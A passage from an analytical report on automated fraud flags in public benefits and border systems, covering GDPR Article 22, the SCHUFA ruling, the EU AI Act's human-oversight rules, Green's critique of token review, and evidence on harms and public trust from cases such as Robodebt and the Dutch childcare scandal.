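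The restriction on fully automated decisions does not apply if a contract makes automation necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards. Public authorities mostly rely on the last of these exceptions. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation, gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example. It adds that the safeguards should include human intervention, an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision. A government can therefore fully automate decisions to stop benefits if it first passes a law with suitable safeguards.

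Fully automated decisions also can't normally use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Nationality is not in that category, so this rule alone would not have barred the Dutch benefits office, Toeslagen, from scoring parents on whether they were Dutch citizens.

The gap comes from the word "solely" in Article 22, which may not apply if an official formally makes the decision, even after only five seconds on the case. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* calls processing automated when it happens "without human intervention". *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, guidance from the British regulator, the ICO, on the UK's former version of the article, likewise required "no human involvement". Under a literal reading of this guidance, a single click by an official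 would be enough to avoid the article.

Regulators have tried to prevent token human review. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes European guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the ICO's view that Article 22 still applies to a decision that somebody has merely "rubberstamped". But guidance has less legal force than legislation, and claimants can rarely see how much work an official did. HMRC, for example, says its staff decided on every child benefit suspension, although they suspended payments in every inquiry.

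### How the SCHUFA judgment narrowed the gap

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a case about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her its data on her and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to tell her which factors it used and how much each counted, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

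If SCHUFA was right that it made no decision, OQ could not get a full explanation from anybody, because the lender that made the decision didn't have the information SCHUFA held. The German court that referred the case called this a "lacuna in legal protection", according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). Toeslagen's officials were in much the same position as the lender, because they couldn't tell parents why the model had flagged them.

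The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the Court relied on the German court's account that lenders refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected even if they don't invoke it, according to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. That matters for benefit claimants, who often don't know that software selected them. The case then went back to the German court, which had to decide whether national law authorized the scoring, according to Michalsons.

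It is uncertain how far the ruling extends to flags by public authorities. HMRC's travel checks are a close parallel, since the Home Office produced the matches and HMRC relied on them to suspend payments. The ruling doesn't bind British courts, but a similar scheme in an EU country would probably meet its "draws strongly" test. The Dutch childcare model is a harder case because officials didn't see its scores, and they left the benefit unchanged or raised it after 37 percent of flags. A parent could argue that the flag was itself a decision, because new applicants received nothing during a check that sometimes took months. That argument would succeed only if a court accepted that the delay was serious enough.

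The CJEU did not define "strongly" as a percentage, so the rate at which reviewers override the system may become evidence in these disputes, although a low rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, avoids the problem with "solely" by regulating high-risk systems even when a person formally makes the decision. Article 14 sets out the Act's rules on human oversight.

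Its first three paragraphs contain the general duties. Providers, the organizations that develop a system or put it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. A provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organization that uses the system.

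The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable overseers to do. The right-hand column applies each clause to cases like those described earlier.

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for faults | Know that flight records may not show a return by ferry |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Recognize that a flag may make weak evidence seem stronger |
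| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a similarity score is not the probability of a match |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Clear a flagged claim |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Halt new suspensions when eligible families start calling |

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and they cover what overseers must be able to do, not how many errors they must catch. Clause (b) requires only that overseers be aware of automation bias, and awareness did not stop Skitka's students from following many wrong instructions.

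Clause (c) has a similar weakness. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that tools for explaining AI can reassure people that a biased model is unbiased, and that there is no settled way to measure how good an explanation is. Article 26 also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the Act sets no minimum time per case, and an official with full authority to override a flag may still have no evidence to justify doing so.

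The fifth paragraph adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified it. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as passport gates.

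Requiring separate verification should make the second check more useful, but EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These areas include the uses where a wrongful match is most likely to lead to detention.

Article 26 also bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a retrospective search. Here again, the word "solely" leaves it unclear how much other evidence the police need. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams is stricter, because it requires independent evidence even for a line-up.

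### Which systems count as high-risk, and from when

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help public authorities assess eligibility for essential benefits, or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes remote biometric identification, risk assessments at the border, and several uses in policing, such as assessing the reliability of evidence. Toeslagen's model and Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have counted as high-risk.

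The law treats tax systems more leniently than benefit systems. A recital states that systems that tax and customs authorities use in administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement systems. A model that selects tax returns for an audit may therefore be exempt from duties that apply to one that selects benefit claims, even if the two work in the same way.

The Act also doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, which were among the most harmful systems, would therefore fall outside Article 14, and simple data matching such as HMRC's probably would too.

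The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, which include the public systems described here, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they already used into compliance.

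### Britain, the United States and Australia

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts the rule against rubber-stamping into legislation. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, but the Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful". Ministers can make regulations on what kinds of involvement count.

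The Act also loosened the restrictions on solely automated decisions. It keeps a general ban mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In most other cases, an organization may automate the decision if it informs the person and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. So although more decisions may count as automated, the Act forbids fewer of them. A right to human intervention may come too late for a family that lives on benefits if the payment has already stopped.

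Other British laws apply whether or not a decision is solely automated, and the barristers' magazine Counsel describes several ways to challenge benefit decisions. The Social Security Act 1998 allows computers to make decisions but presumes that a person is responsible for operating them. Claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal. An official who treats a rule or score as binding when the law requires judgment may also be "fettering" their discretion, and a claimant could raise this objection even if the official had opened the file.

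In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. A system can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should have access to timely human review and an appeal where appropriate.

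Agencies have to stop using high-impact systems that don't comply with the memorandum, but their chief AI officers can grant waivers. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them, about 12 percent, as high-impact (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). The memorandum doesn't bind state benefits agencies or local police, and a later administration could withdraw it.

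In Australia, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a new legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The government consulted on a framework in late 2024. A narrower change, in the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, takes effect on December 10, 2026. It requires organizations covered by the privacy law, including federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions a computer program makes or substantially helps to make. The requirement covers systems with a human reviewer, but a person cannot learn from a general privacy policy that software flagged them.

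Australia also replaced the tribunal whose rulings against Robodebt had led to no wider change. The new Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024, has a guidance and appeals panel that can consider questions affecting many people. The panel could make it harder for a department to keep using a method after repeatedly losing cases over it.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

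Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and policies on human oversight. Of these, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasized human discretion and 7 called for "meaningful" involvement. He objects mainly that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms, while most research suggests they can't do so reliably.

The policies on meaningful oversight generally call for reviewers who have the authority to override the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that none of these solves the problem. Many officials can already override algorithms, but they often do so badly. Explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Article 14 relies on much the same measures, so his criticism applies to it too.

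Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm by making faulty tools seem acceptable. When critics object that a tool is inaccurate or unfair, an agency can answer that a human makes the final decision, and it then faces less pressure to fix or drop the tool. If something goes wrong, managers and vendors can blame the reviewer. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Williams, their chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. According to Green, the chief had put the software's error rate at 96 percent.

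The Home Office has made a similar argument for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement. In its privacy assessment, quoted in Biometric Update's *UK Home Office publishes LFR privacy assessment for immigration enforcement*, it says the technology "does not make enforcement decisions" because humans review every alert. The reviewers may judge alerts well, but their presence alone is not evidence of that.

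Green's other main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court required judges to use their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this contradictory because he sees no reason to use a score that may not change a sentence. This goes too far, because a score can make no difference in one case and still be a legitimate factor in others. But he rightly points out that the court assumed judges could limit a score's influence after seeing it, and research gives reasons to doubt that they can.

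### His proposal: first show that oversight works

Green wants agencies to justify both the algorithm and the human review of it before they adopt the system for high-stakes decisions. He does not want to remove human reviewers.

An agency would first have to rule out uses that are unacceptable no matter how accurate the software is. Green puts police facial recognition in this group. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

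| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only software | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit |

Under this test, only people should have decided whether claimants meant to deceive Michigan's unemployment agency. Checking whether a family lives in the UK requires less discretion. But travel records are unreliable evidence of residence, so HMRC would have had to show that its staff made better decisions with those records than without them.

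To show this, developers would run experiments, starting with laypeople because such studies are quick and cheap. They would then test the staff who would use the system. If the software and staff together did not improve decisions, the agency could not adopt the system. Agencies would also have to keep monitoring the system after launch, since good early results may not last, as with DWP's housing benefit tool.

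The agency would then have to publish its evidence and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's permission to use surveillance technology. Under Green's procedure, Amsterdam's elected councillors would have voted on Smart Check before its pilot.

The AI Act requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must describe the human oversight, but it need not include evidence that the overseers catch errors, which Green's proposal would require.

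### Overrides, written reasons and audits

Reviewers may be able to do more than Green's evidence suggests when they can find out new facts. Much of that evidence concerns predictions whose outcomes aren't known yet, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A benefits official, however, can often establish the truth by calling an employer or reading a school letter. HMRC's staff cleared thousands of families after asking them for evidence. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's call workers overrode many of their tool's errors. These examples support giving reviewers time and access to evidence, but an agency would still need to test whether its reviewers use them well.

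Another common proposal is to monitor how often staff override a system. Some regulators treat very frequent agreement with a system as a sign that its decisions are in effect automated. Green objects that a tool needing many overrides should be improved or dropped. If a tool is accurate, treating agreement as a warning sign could also encourage staff to reject correct flags to appear independent. Green still supports tracking overrides to see whether staff treat racial groups differently. Override rates would be more useful if agencies published them with an independent estimate of how many flags are correct.

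Agencies can also require written reasons. Allegheny County requires workers to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval, a practice that Green thinks researchers should evaluate. But this makes accepting a flag easier than overriding it. A better rule for wrongful flags would require reviewers to justify upholding a flag with evidence other than the flag itself. Instead of writing "The travel record shows no return," a reviewer would have to write something like "The school confirmed by letter that the child left in March." Someone hearing an appeal could then check the letter.

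The public approval that Green demands could also be slow to get. Caputo describes a recent revision of a US air pollution standard that took three years and 700,000 public comments to change one number. Agencies update software far more often than every three years. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, and repeat the legal process only after a material change. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against established standards. One audit could then support many decisions, which would cost less than examining the system again in every appeal.

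Caputo's approach could work alongside Green's testing, as long as the audits covered the reviewers as well as the software. Otherwise, courts might defer to an agency whose model had passed every test even though its staff approved every wrongful flag. Even a well-audited system will wrongly flag some people, and those people need an official who can correct the mistake.

### Helios and the power to correct a record

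In November 2026, the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a system that lets border officers search watchlists held in separate databases. Helios searches and matches records, and none of the faults in the case involved machine learning.

According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, a dedicated team corrected errors as they came up until Helios replaced an older system on October 2, 2024. Helios users could not amend records themselves and had to rely on whoever owned the original data. But the Home Office had not set up a system for reporting errors to the owners. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it "virtually impossible" to identify the record that needed correcting.

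Over the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office acknowledged that other errors may have gone unreported because staff didn't know how to report them. It introduced a temporary online form on October 25, 2025, more than a year after the launch. Officers could now identify cases by reference number, according to Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*.

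By March 2026, staff had used the form to report more than 6,500 incidents, or roughly 40 to 50 a day, compared with about nine a day in the first ten days. The Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. A backlog may explain part of the increase, but staff were clearly finding many real errors.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets overseers reverse an AI system's output, but it does not give them the power to correct the underlying data. An officer who doubts a match can question the traveler and let them through, but unless someone corrects the record, the next officer will see the same warning and may stop the same person again.

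The ICO relied on a more general duty to keep personal data accurate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Home Office Reprimanded After GDPR Failure at the Border* reports that the ICO found breaches of this duty and of related requirements to build data protection into systems. The accuracy duty applies to rules, data matching and machine learning, whether or not a human formally decides. It would have been useful against many of the systems described earlier, though accurate data can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

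The ICO issued a reprimand instead of a fine, partly because of the steps the Home Office had since taken. The number of travelers affected by the errors is unclear. According to the regulator's summary, inaccurate data led to people being wrongly detained for additional checks, but the full announcement refers only to the potential for this. Nobody had complained to the Home Office. According to Infosecurity Magazine, this may be because the department never told people why officers had stopped them.

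## What wrongful flags cost people and public trust

Correcting a record may prevent the next wrongful flag, but by then the person may already have borrowed money, lost a job or stopped claiming benefits. It is hard to say how often this happens. Most research on the harm consists of surveys and interviews with people who know an authority wronged them. These studies are good at showing how one problem leads to another, but rarely how the same people would have fared without the flag.

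### Lost income and debt

The harm can start within days if an authority stops a payment before deciding the case. *Behoeftenonderzoek onder mogelijk gedupeerden van de kinderopvangtoeslag* (Van der Grient and Kay, 2021) surveyed 1,085 parents who had come forward as possible victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Some had given up work or study because their children could no longer go to childcare. Others had fallen behind on their rent or lost their homes.

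Even a temporary interruption can leave people feeling insecure. *Participants' Experiences of the 2018–2019 Government Shutdown* records group discussions with Americans whose food assistance was disrupted by the shutdown rather than by a flag. One participant said the government could take everything away "within a blink of an eye". *Effects on mental health of a UK welfare reform, Universal Credit* reports that interview studies in Britain have linked Universal Credit to food insecurity and worse health. Those findings cover the whole benefit, including its sanctions, so they don't show how much of the harm came from late payments.

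There is far more research on debt, though most of it shows only association. *Relationship Between Debt and Depression, Anxiety, Stress, or Suicide Ideation in Asia*, a systematic review, cites a European study in which people in indebted households were 22.6 percent more likely to report bad health. Collection costs also appeared to strengthen the link, which is relevant to Michigan's heavy penalties. Ill health can also lead to debt. *Poor mental health is associated with the exacerbation of personal debt problems* examines this effect, and *Understanding vulnerability to self-harm in times of economic hardship and austerity* describes the relationship as running both ways.

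Mistaken debts could help researchers tell whether debt harms health or poor health leads to debt, because the recipient's poor health did not create them. Robodebt, for example, tended to assign large debts to people with uneven earnings and small ones or none to people who had earned the same total evenly. Comparing how the two groups' health changed after the notices went out would give much better evidence of cause than surveying people who owe money.

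### The work of proving innocence

The Canberra Times describes how a man named Taylor cleared himself of a Robodebt by getting payslips from a former employer, and considered himself lucky. SANE, an Australian mental health charity, argues that many recipients with severe mental illness could not have managed the paperwork. SANE gives no count, but the claim is plausible because people had to understand the notice, find old records and meet a deadline.

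An agency may record people as correctly flagged when they can't manage the paperwork. Interviews like those Bennett and colleagues held with Universal Credit claimants can show where a procedure goes wrong, but not how often.

Authorities eventually have to do some of this work themselves. Flawed guidance, not flagging software, led DWP to incorrectly record 26,000 carers as overpaid. Staff will need about two years to review 200,000 cases and find everyone affected, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*.

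### Stigma and illness

One Robodebt recipient said the scheme made him feel "like a criminal and a cheat" (InDaily, *Robodebt victim made to 'feel like a criminal'*, 2023). Other people may treat an accusation as fact. In Van der Grient and Kay's survey, 54 percent of parents very much wanted proof to show creditors that they weren't fraudsters, and 39 percent wanted it for friends and family. Some felt humiliated when their employer found out. Gilman reports that people in Michigan were refused homes and jobs because of damaged credit scores, and warns that a fraud accusation can stay in databases for the rest of a person's life.

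The British Post Office scandal provides some evidence on illness among people who were wrongly accused. The Post Office accused branch managers of theft and fraud based on faulty accounting software called Horizon. *Psychological support for people affected by scandals* cites research on 101 managers and employees who had been wrongly accused, investigated or convicted. The research found significant post-traumatic stress symptoms in 67 percent and depressive symptoms in 60 percent, regardless of how their cases had ended. These rates are very high, but the research can't show exactly how much of the illness the accusations caused.

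In the Dutch survey, 38 percent of parents said the affair still caused them big problems with their wellbeing. The survey also asked about money, work, housing, home life, and friends and relatives, and 41 percent of parents had no big problems left in any of the six areas. The survey had no comparison group, and parents who were doing badly may have been more willing to take part, or less able to.

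*Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), by the Dutch statistics office CBS, is the study with the strongest design. It examined only whether the scandal had led courts to impose more child-protection measures, such as placing a family under supervision, and found no average effect. Researchers matched just under 5,000 parents, all first harmed by the tax authority between 2012 and 2018, with similar recipients of childcare benefit who were not registered as victims, and followed both groups for three years.

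Even before the authority harmed them, the victims' families were subject to more child-protection measures than other recipients' families, because more of the victims were single parents or had low incomes. Afterwards the rate did not rise significantly, and it was no higher than in the matched group. Researchers who surveyed only victims could easily have attributed the existing difference to the scandal.

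CBS did not study harm to health, relationships or finances. It also had no data on the size of the debts, so it could not separate parents who owed €1,500 from those who owed €50,000. The researchers stress that some families may have come under child protection because of the scandal.

While Robodebt's effects were still emerging, people disputed whether the scheme had contributed to suicides. InDaily's *Poverty, mental health and Centrelink* (2020) reports that the mothers of two men who died after receiving debt notices wrote to a Senate inquiry in response to Kathryn Campbell, head of the Department of Social Services, who had called claims that people died because of the debts "not correct". Individual deaths cannot show how much the notices raised the risk of suicide among all recipients, but that uncertainty did not justify ruling out a contribution.

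### Avoiding help afterwards

People who have been wrongly flagged may stop claiming money they are entitled to. In the Dutch survey, 53 percent of parents were afraid to apply for childcare benefit or similar allowances again, and only 23 percent felt confident about doing so. In Australia, an advocate named Boyle described a client who feared losing her job during the pandemic but would not ask the benefits agency for help in case it led to another debt (The New Daily, 2022). Taylor said he would never claim welfare again.

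The fear can spread to people who were never flagged. In *Staat van Gezinnen 2025 Kinderopvang* (2025), Dutch parents said they worried about making a mistake and having to repay a large sum, and that the childcare scandal had greatly affected their trust in the system. Even some university-educated parents did not understand the rules. Parents saw the system as a reason not to take a job or work longer hours, though the cost of childcare and the link between benefits and income also discouraged them.

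Experiments give better evidence of cause, but only for what people say they would do. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung told 201 American parents and expectant parents that Michigan had miscalculated most payments of a cash benefit for families. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistakes, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely they would be to apply if they needed the money and their own state used the same kind of decision-maker, from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). Those who read about the algorithm were less willing to apply on average, at 3.97 compared with 2.93 for those who read about a person.

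Both groups read about a failure, so the experiment doesn't show how much the failure itself deterred people. The parents also didn't have to give up any money. An agency could study real behavior by checking whether eligible people make fewer claims in the years after a wrongful flag than similar people who weren't wrongly flagged. But it has little financial reason to do so, because it spends less when eligible people don't claim.

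### Why repayment comes too late

A refund returns the money an authority took, but it usually doesn't cover the interest on what the person borrowed in the meantime, and it can't restore a lost tenancy or marriage. A delay that costs the agency almost nothing can therefore ruin someone without savings.

By the time of the Dutch survey, 47 percent of the parents had received €30,000 from the government, slightly more than the average of €27,000 that parents said the tax authority had demanded. Among parents the government had recognized as victims, most of whom had been paid, 31 percent still had debts that worried them, compared with 34 percent of all parents. The money may have helped more than these figures suggest, because the recognized victims may have started with larger debts.

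When Van der Grient and Kay asked parents what they most needed to come to terms with what had happened, 40 percent chose getting money quickly and 42 percent chose an explanation and apologies. Of the parents entitled to the €30,000, 89 percent had not heard the outcome of the full review of their case, and 70 percent of all parents did not really know how much they were owed.

### Has trust in government fallen?

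After the Robodebt Royal Commission reported, Mental Health Australia's *Public policy* stated that the scheme had "undeniably weakened public trust". A commentary for the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *The other cost of Robodebt* series claimed that it had damaged trust in government, automation and the media. Neither measured this, though testimony like Taylor's shows that some recipients did lose trust. *Distress amplification* (2023), a report on recipients by the think tank Per Capita, connects the lack of personal contact with feelings of helplessness and injustice, but it does not measure how trust changed.

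The Dutch evidence is better but mixed. Kanne and Driessen (2021), in *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties*, surveyed 1,448 adults in March 2021, two months after the government resigned. Seventy-one percent said the scandal had hurt their trust in government. Yet several direct measures of trust were higher than three years earlier, before the scandal became widely known.

| Share with a fair amount or a lot of trust | February 2018 | March 2021 |
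|---|---|---|
| Ministers | 45% | 49% |
| Members of parliament | 43% | 49% |
| Mayors | 68% | 67% |
| European Union | 31% | 43% |

People may have used the question about the scandal to express disapproval, even if their overall trust had not changed. Or trust may have risen for another reason, such as the pandemic, and might have risen further without the scandal. The large increase in trust in the European Union, which had nothing to do with childcare benefit, fits this second explanation. The survey is good evidence that the scandal upset people, but it can't show how much the scandal reduced trust.

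The loss of trust seems clearer among the victims. In the survey by Van der Grient and Kay, 64 percent of parents had little or no trust in government, compared with 45 percent of the general public that March. The few parents who still trusted the government were those the scandal had hurt least. But the two surveys used different scales, and many victims may have trusted the government less than average even before the scandal. The interviewers also worked for the government body handling compensation, so some parents may have softened their answers, and the most distrustful may have refused to take part.

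Repeated surveys of the same parents would show whether trust recovers after compensation. In the parliamentary motion *Motie van de leden Azarkan en Van Raan*, Azarkan and Van Raan (2021) asked the government to measure the victims' trust every quarter.

Victims' distrust seems to have spread beyond the office responsible. Municipalities did not run the childcare benefit and were offering the parents help by 2021, but 43 percent of the parents had little or no trust in their own municipality. The researchers thought this was partly because parents saw the municipality as part of the government. Parents who were getting municipal help rated it 7.2 out of 10 on average, so contact with a helpful office may repair some of the damage, unless distrust keeps people from making contact. Trust in mayors barely changed among the general public, which suggests that any spread to local government was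 mostly limited to those directly affected.

### Do people forgive software less than officials?

People quickly lose trust in algorithms after an error but more readily excuse similar mistakes by humans, according to earlier research reviewed in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025). Longoni and colleagues tested whether this loss of trust extends to other algorithms. They took real news stories, including one about a Michigan couple wrongly accused of unemployment fraud, and varied whether an algorithm or a person had made the mistake. Participants rated how likely a different algorithm or person, working for another government, was to make a similar mistake.

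In the three experiments based on these stories, participants expected another algorithm to fail more than they expected another person to. The gap was about half a point on a seven-point scale, even among people who worked in technology. In a later experiment, the gap largely reflected a belief that government algorithms are much alike. It disappeared when participants read that states used different contractors and very different systems.

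The participants had some basis for their inference. Michigan and Australia built their systems separately, but both spread people's earnings evenly over periods when they might not have worked. News of one failure is a good reason to check whether another agency has made the same mistake, but it is weak evidence that the other agency has.

People can also lose confidence in software without excusing those who chose it. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, found that participants held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. They held an organization more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself. An agency that buys a system from a contractor may therefore face less blame for the same harm.

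Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in the UK short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail services run by humans or with AI. Descriptions that emphasized faster, more efficient service increased trust but also made people feel that citizens had less control. Trust and perceived control both fell sharply when the description stressed that nobody could understand the AI's decisions, that the government could no longer manage without it, or that people had no good way to challenge it. These descriptions did not include a wrongful flag. Parents in the Netherlands who could not find out why officials had stopped their benefit faced two of these problems in real life.

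### Does a human reviewer restore trust?

In another experiment, Longoni and colleagues told two groups of participants that an algorithm in Michigan had miscalculated most of the disability benefits it handled. One group then rated how likely an Ohio algorithm was to make errors if it made the final decision. The other rated an Ohio algorithm that would only assist a human decision-maker. A third group read about a human failure in Michigan and rated how likely a person in Ohio was to make errors.

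| Decision-maker in Ohio | Expected likelihood of errors (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 5.39 |
| Person alone | 4.60 |
| Algorithm with a person making the final decision | 4.30 |

Adding a person removed the extra distrust. But the failed Michigan algorithm had worked alone, so the experiment shows only that people find the promise of human review reassuring. It does not show that they would still be reassured after a system with human review had failed. The Dutch childcare system had human reviewers, and its victims still lost trust.

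The participants also knew nothing about how well the reviewer worked. A careless reviewer would presumably have reassured them as much as a careful one, which supports Green's warning that oversight can make a faulty tool seem acceptable.

### The authorities' case

Missed errors cost money too. DWP overpaid £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3 percent of its benefit spending, and auditors have qualified its accounts for 37 years in a row because of fraud and error. In the United States, Gilman cites an estimate that criminals stole $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, often using other people's identities. Gilman, a strong critic of automated fraud detection, accepts that governments need to fight fraud.

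Visible fraud could also make voters less willing to pay for benefits. In Kanne and Driessen's survey, 27 percent of those who wanted further consequences after the Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal said the government should tackle fraud more firmly. However, overpayments include mistakes by both claimants and officials. Officials caused about £1 billion of DWP's total, and the Public Accounts Committee complained that the department had concentrated on claimants' errors.

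Without flags, an authority would have to check people at random, check everyone or do fewer checks. Checking everyone burdens many more people who have done nothing wrong. *'First, do no harm'* describes how the UK reassessed more than a million people on its main out-of-work disability benefit after 2010, while doctors and disability groups warned that the process was harming patients' mental health. A good flag can spare most people from such checks, but an authority still has to decide how reliable a flag must be before acting on it.

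### How strong does the evidence need to be?

Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *B* the gain from stopping a real wrong payment, and *C* the harm of acting against someone who was entitled to the money. Acting on the flag brings an average gain of *pB* and an average harm of (1 − *p*)*C*. The gain is larger when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose *B* is £2,000. If a wrongful action leads only to a letter and a telephone call and does £50 of harm, acting is worthwhile when more than about 2 percent of flags are right. If it stops the rent money and does £1,000 of harm, the threshold rises to 33 percent, so a flag that is too weak to justify suspending payments can still justify asking the person a question.

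An authority that underestimates *C* will accept evidence that is too weak. If it suspends payments to 100 people when only 5 percent of its flags are right, about 95 of them will be wrongly suspended.

| Harm assumed per wrongful suspension | Gain from 5 correct suspensions | Harm from 95 wrongful ones | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £10,000 | £4,750 | £5,250 gain |
| £1,000 | £10,000 | £95,000 | £85,000 loss |

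If the true harm is £1,000, the authority will record a success while doing more than nine times as much harm as good.

*C* is easy to underestimate because little of it appears in an agency's accounts. HMRC's compensation for wrongly stopped child benefit comes to about 22 pence for each eligible family. If *C* were set at 22 pence, almost any flag would justify a suspension.

Averages can also mislead when a few people suffer most of the harm. If 99 wrongly flagged people each lose £50 in time and worry, and one loses her home, a harm of £50,000, the average is about £550. Including her raises the threshold from 2 percent to nearly 22 percent, but a survey of 50 people could easily miss her.

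*B* should include only what the authority gains by taking this action instead of a milder one. HMRC's estimated savings were roughly £6,300 per ineligible claim. With 39 percent of its flags right, those savings would outweigh an average harm of up to about £4,000 per eligible family. But HMRC could have made most of those savings by writing to families first. For a family with two children, stopping child benefit immediately instead of a month later saves about £195 if they have moved abroad. The immediate suspension was therefore worthwhile only if losing the money without warning did less than about £125 of harm to the average eligible family. Some of these families waited more than two months for their payments to resume.
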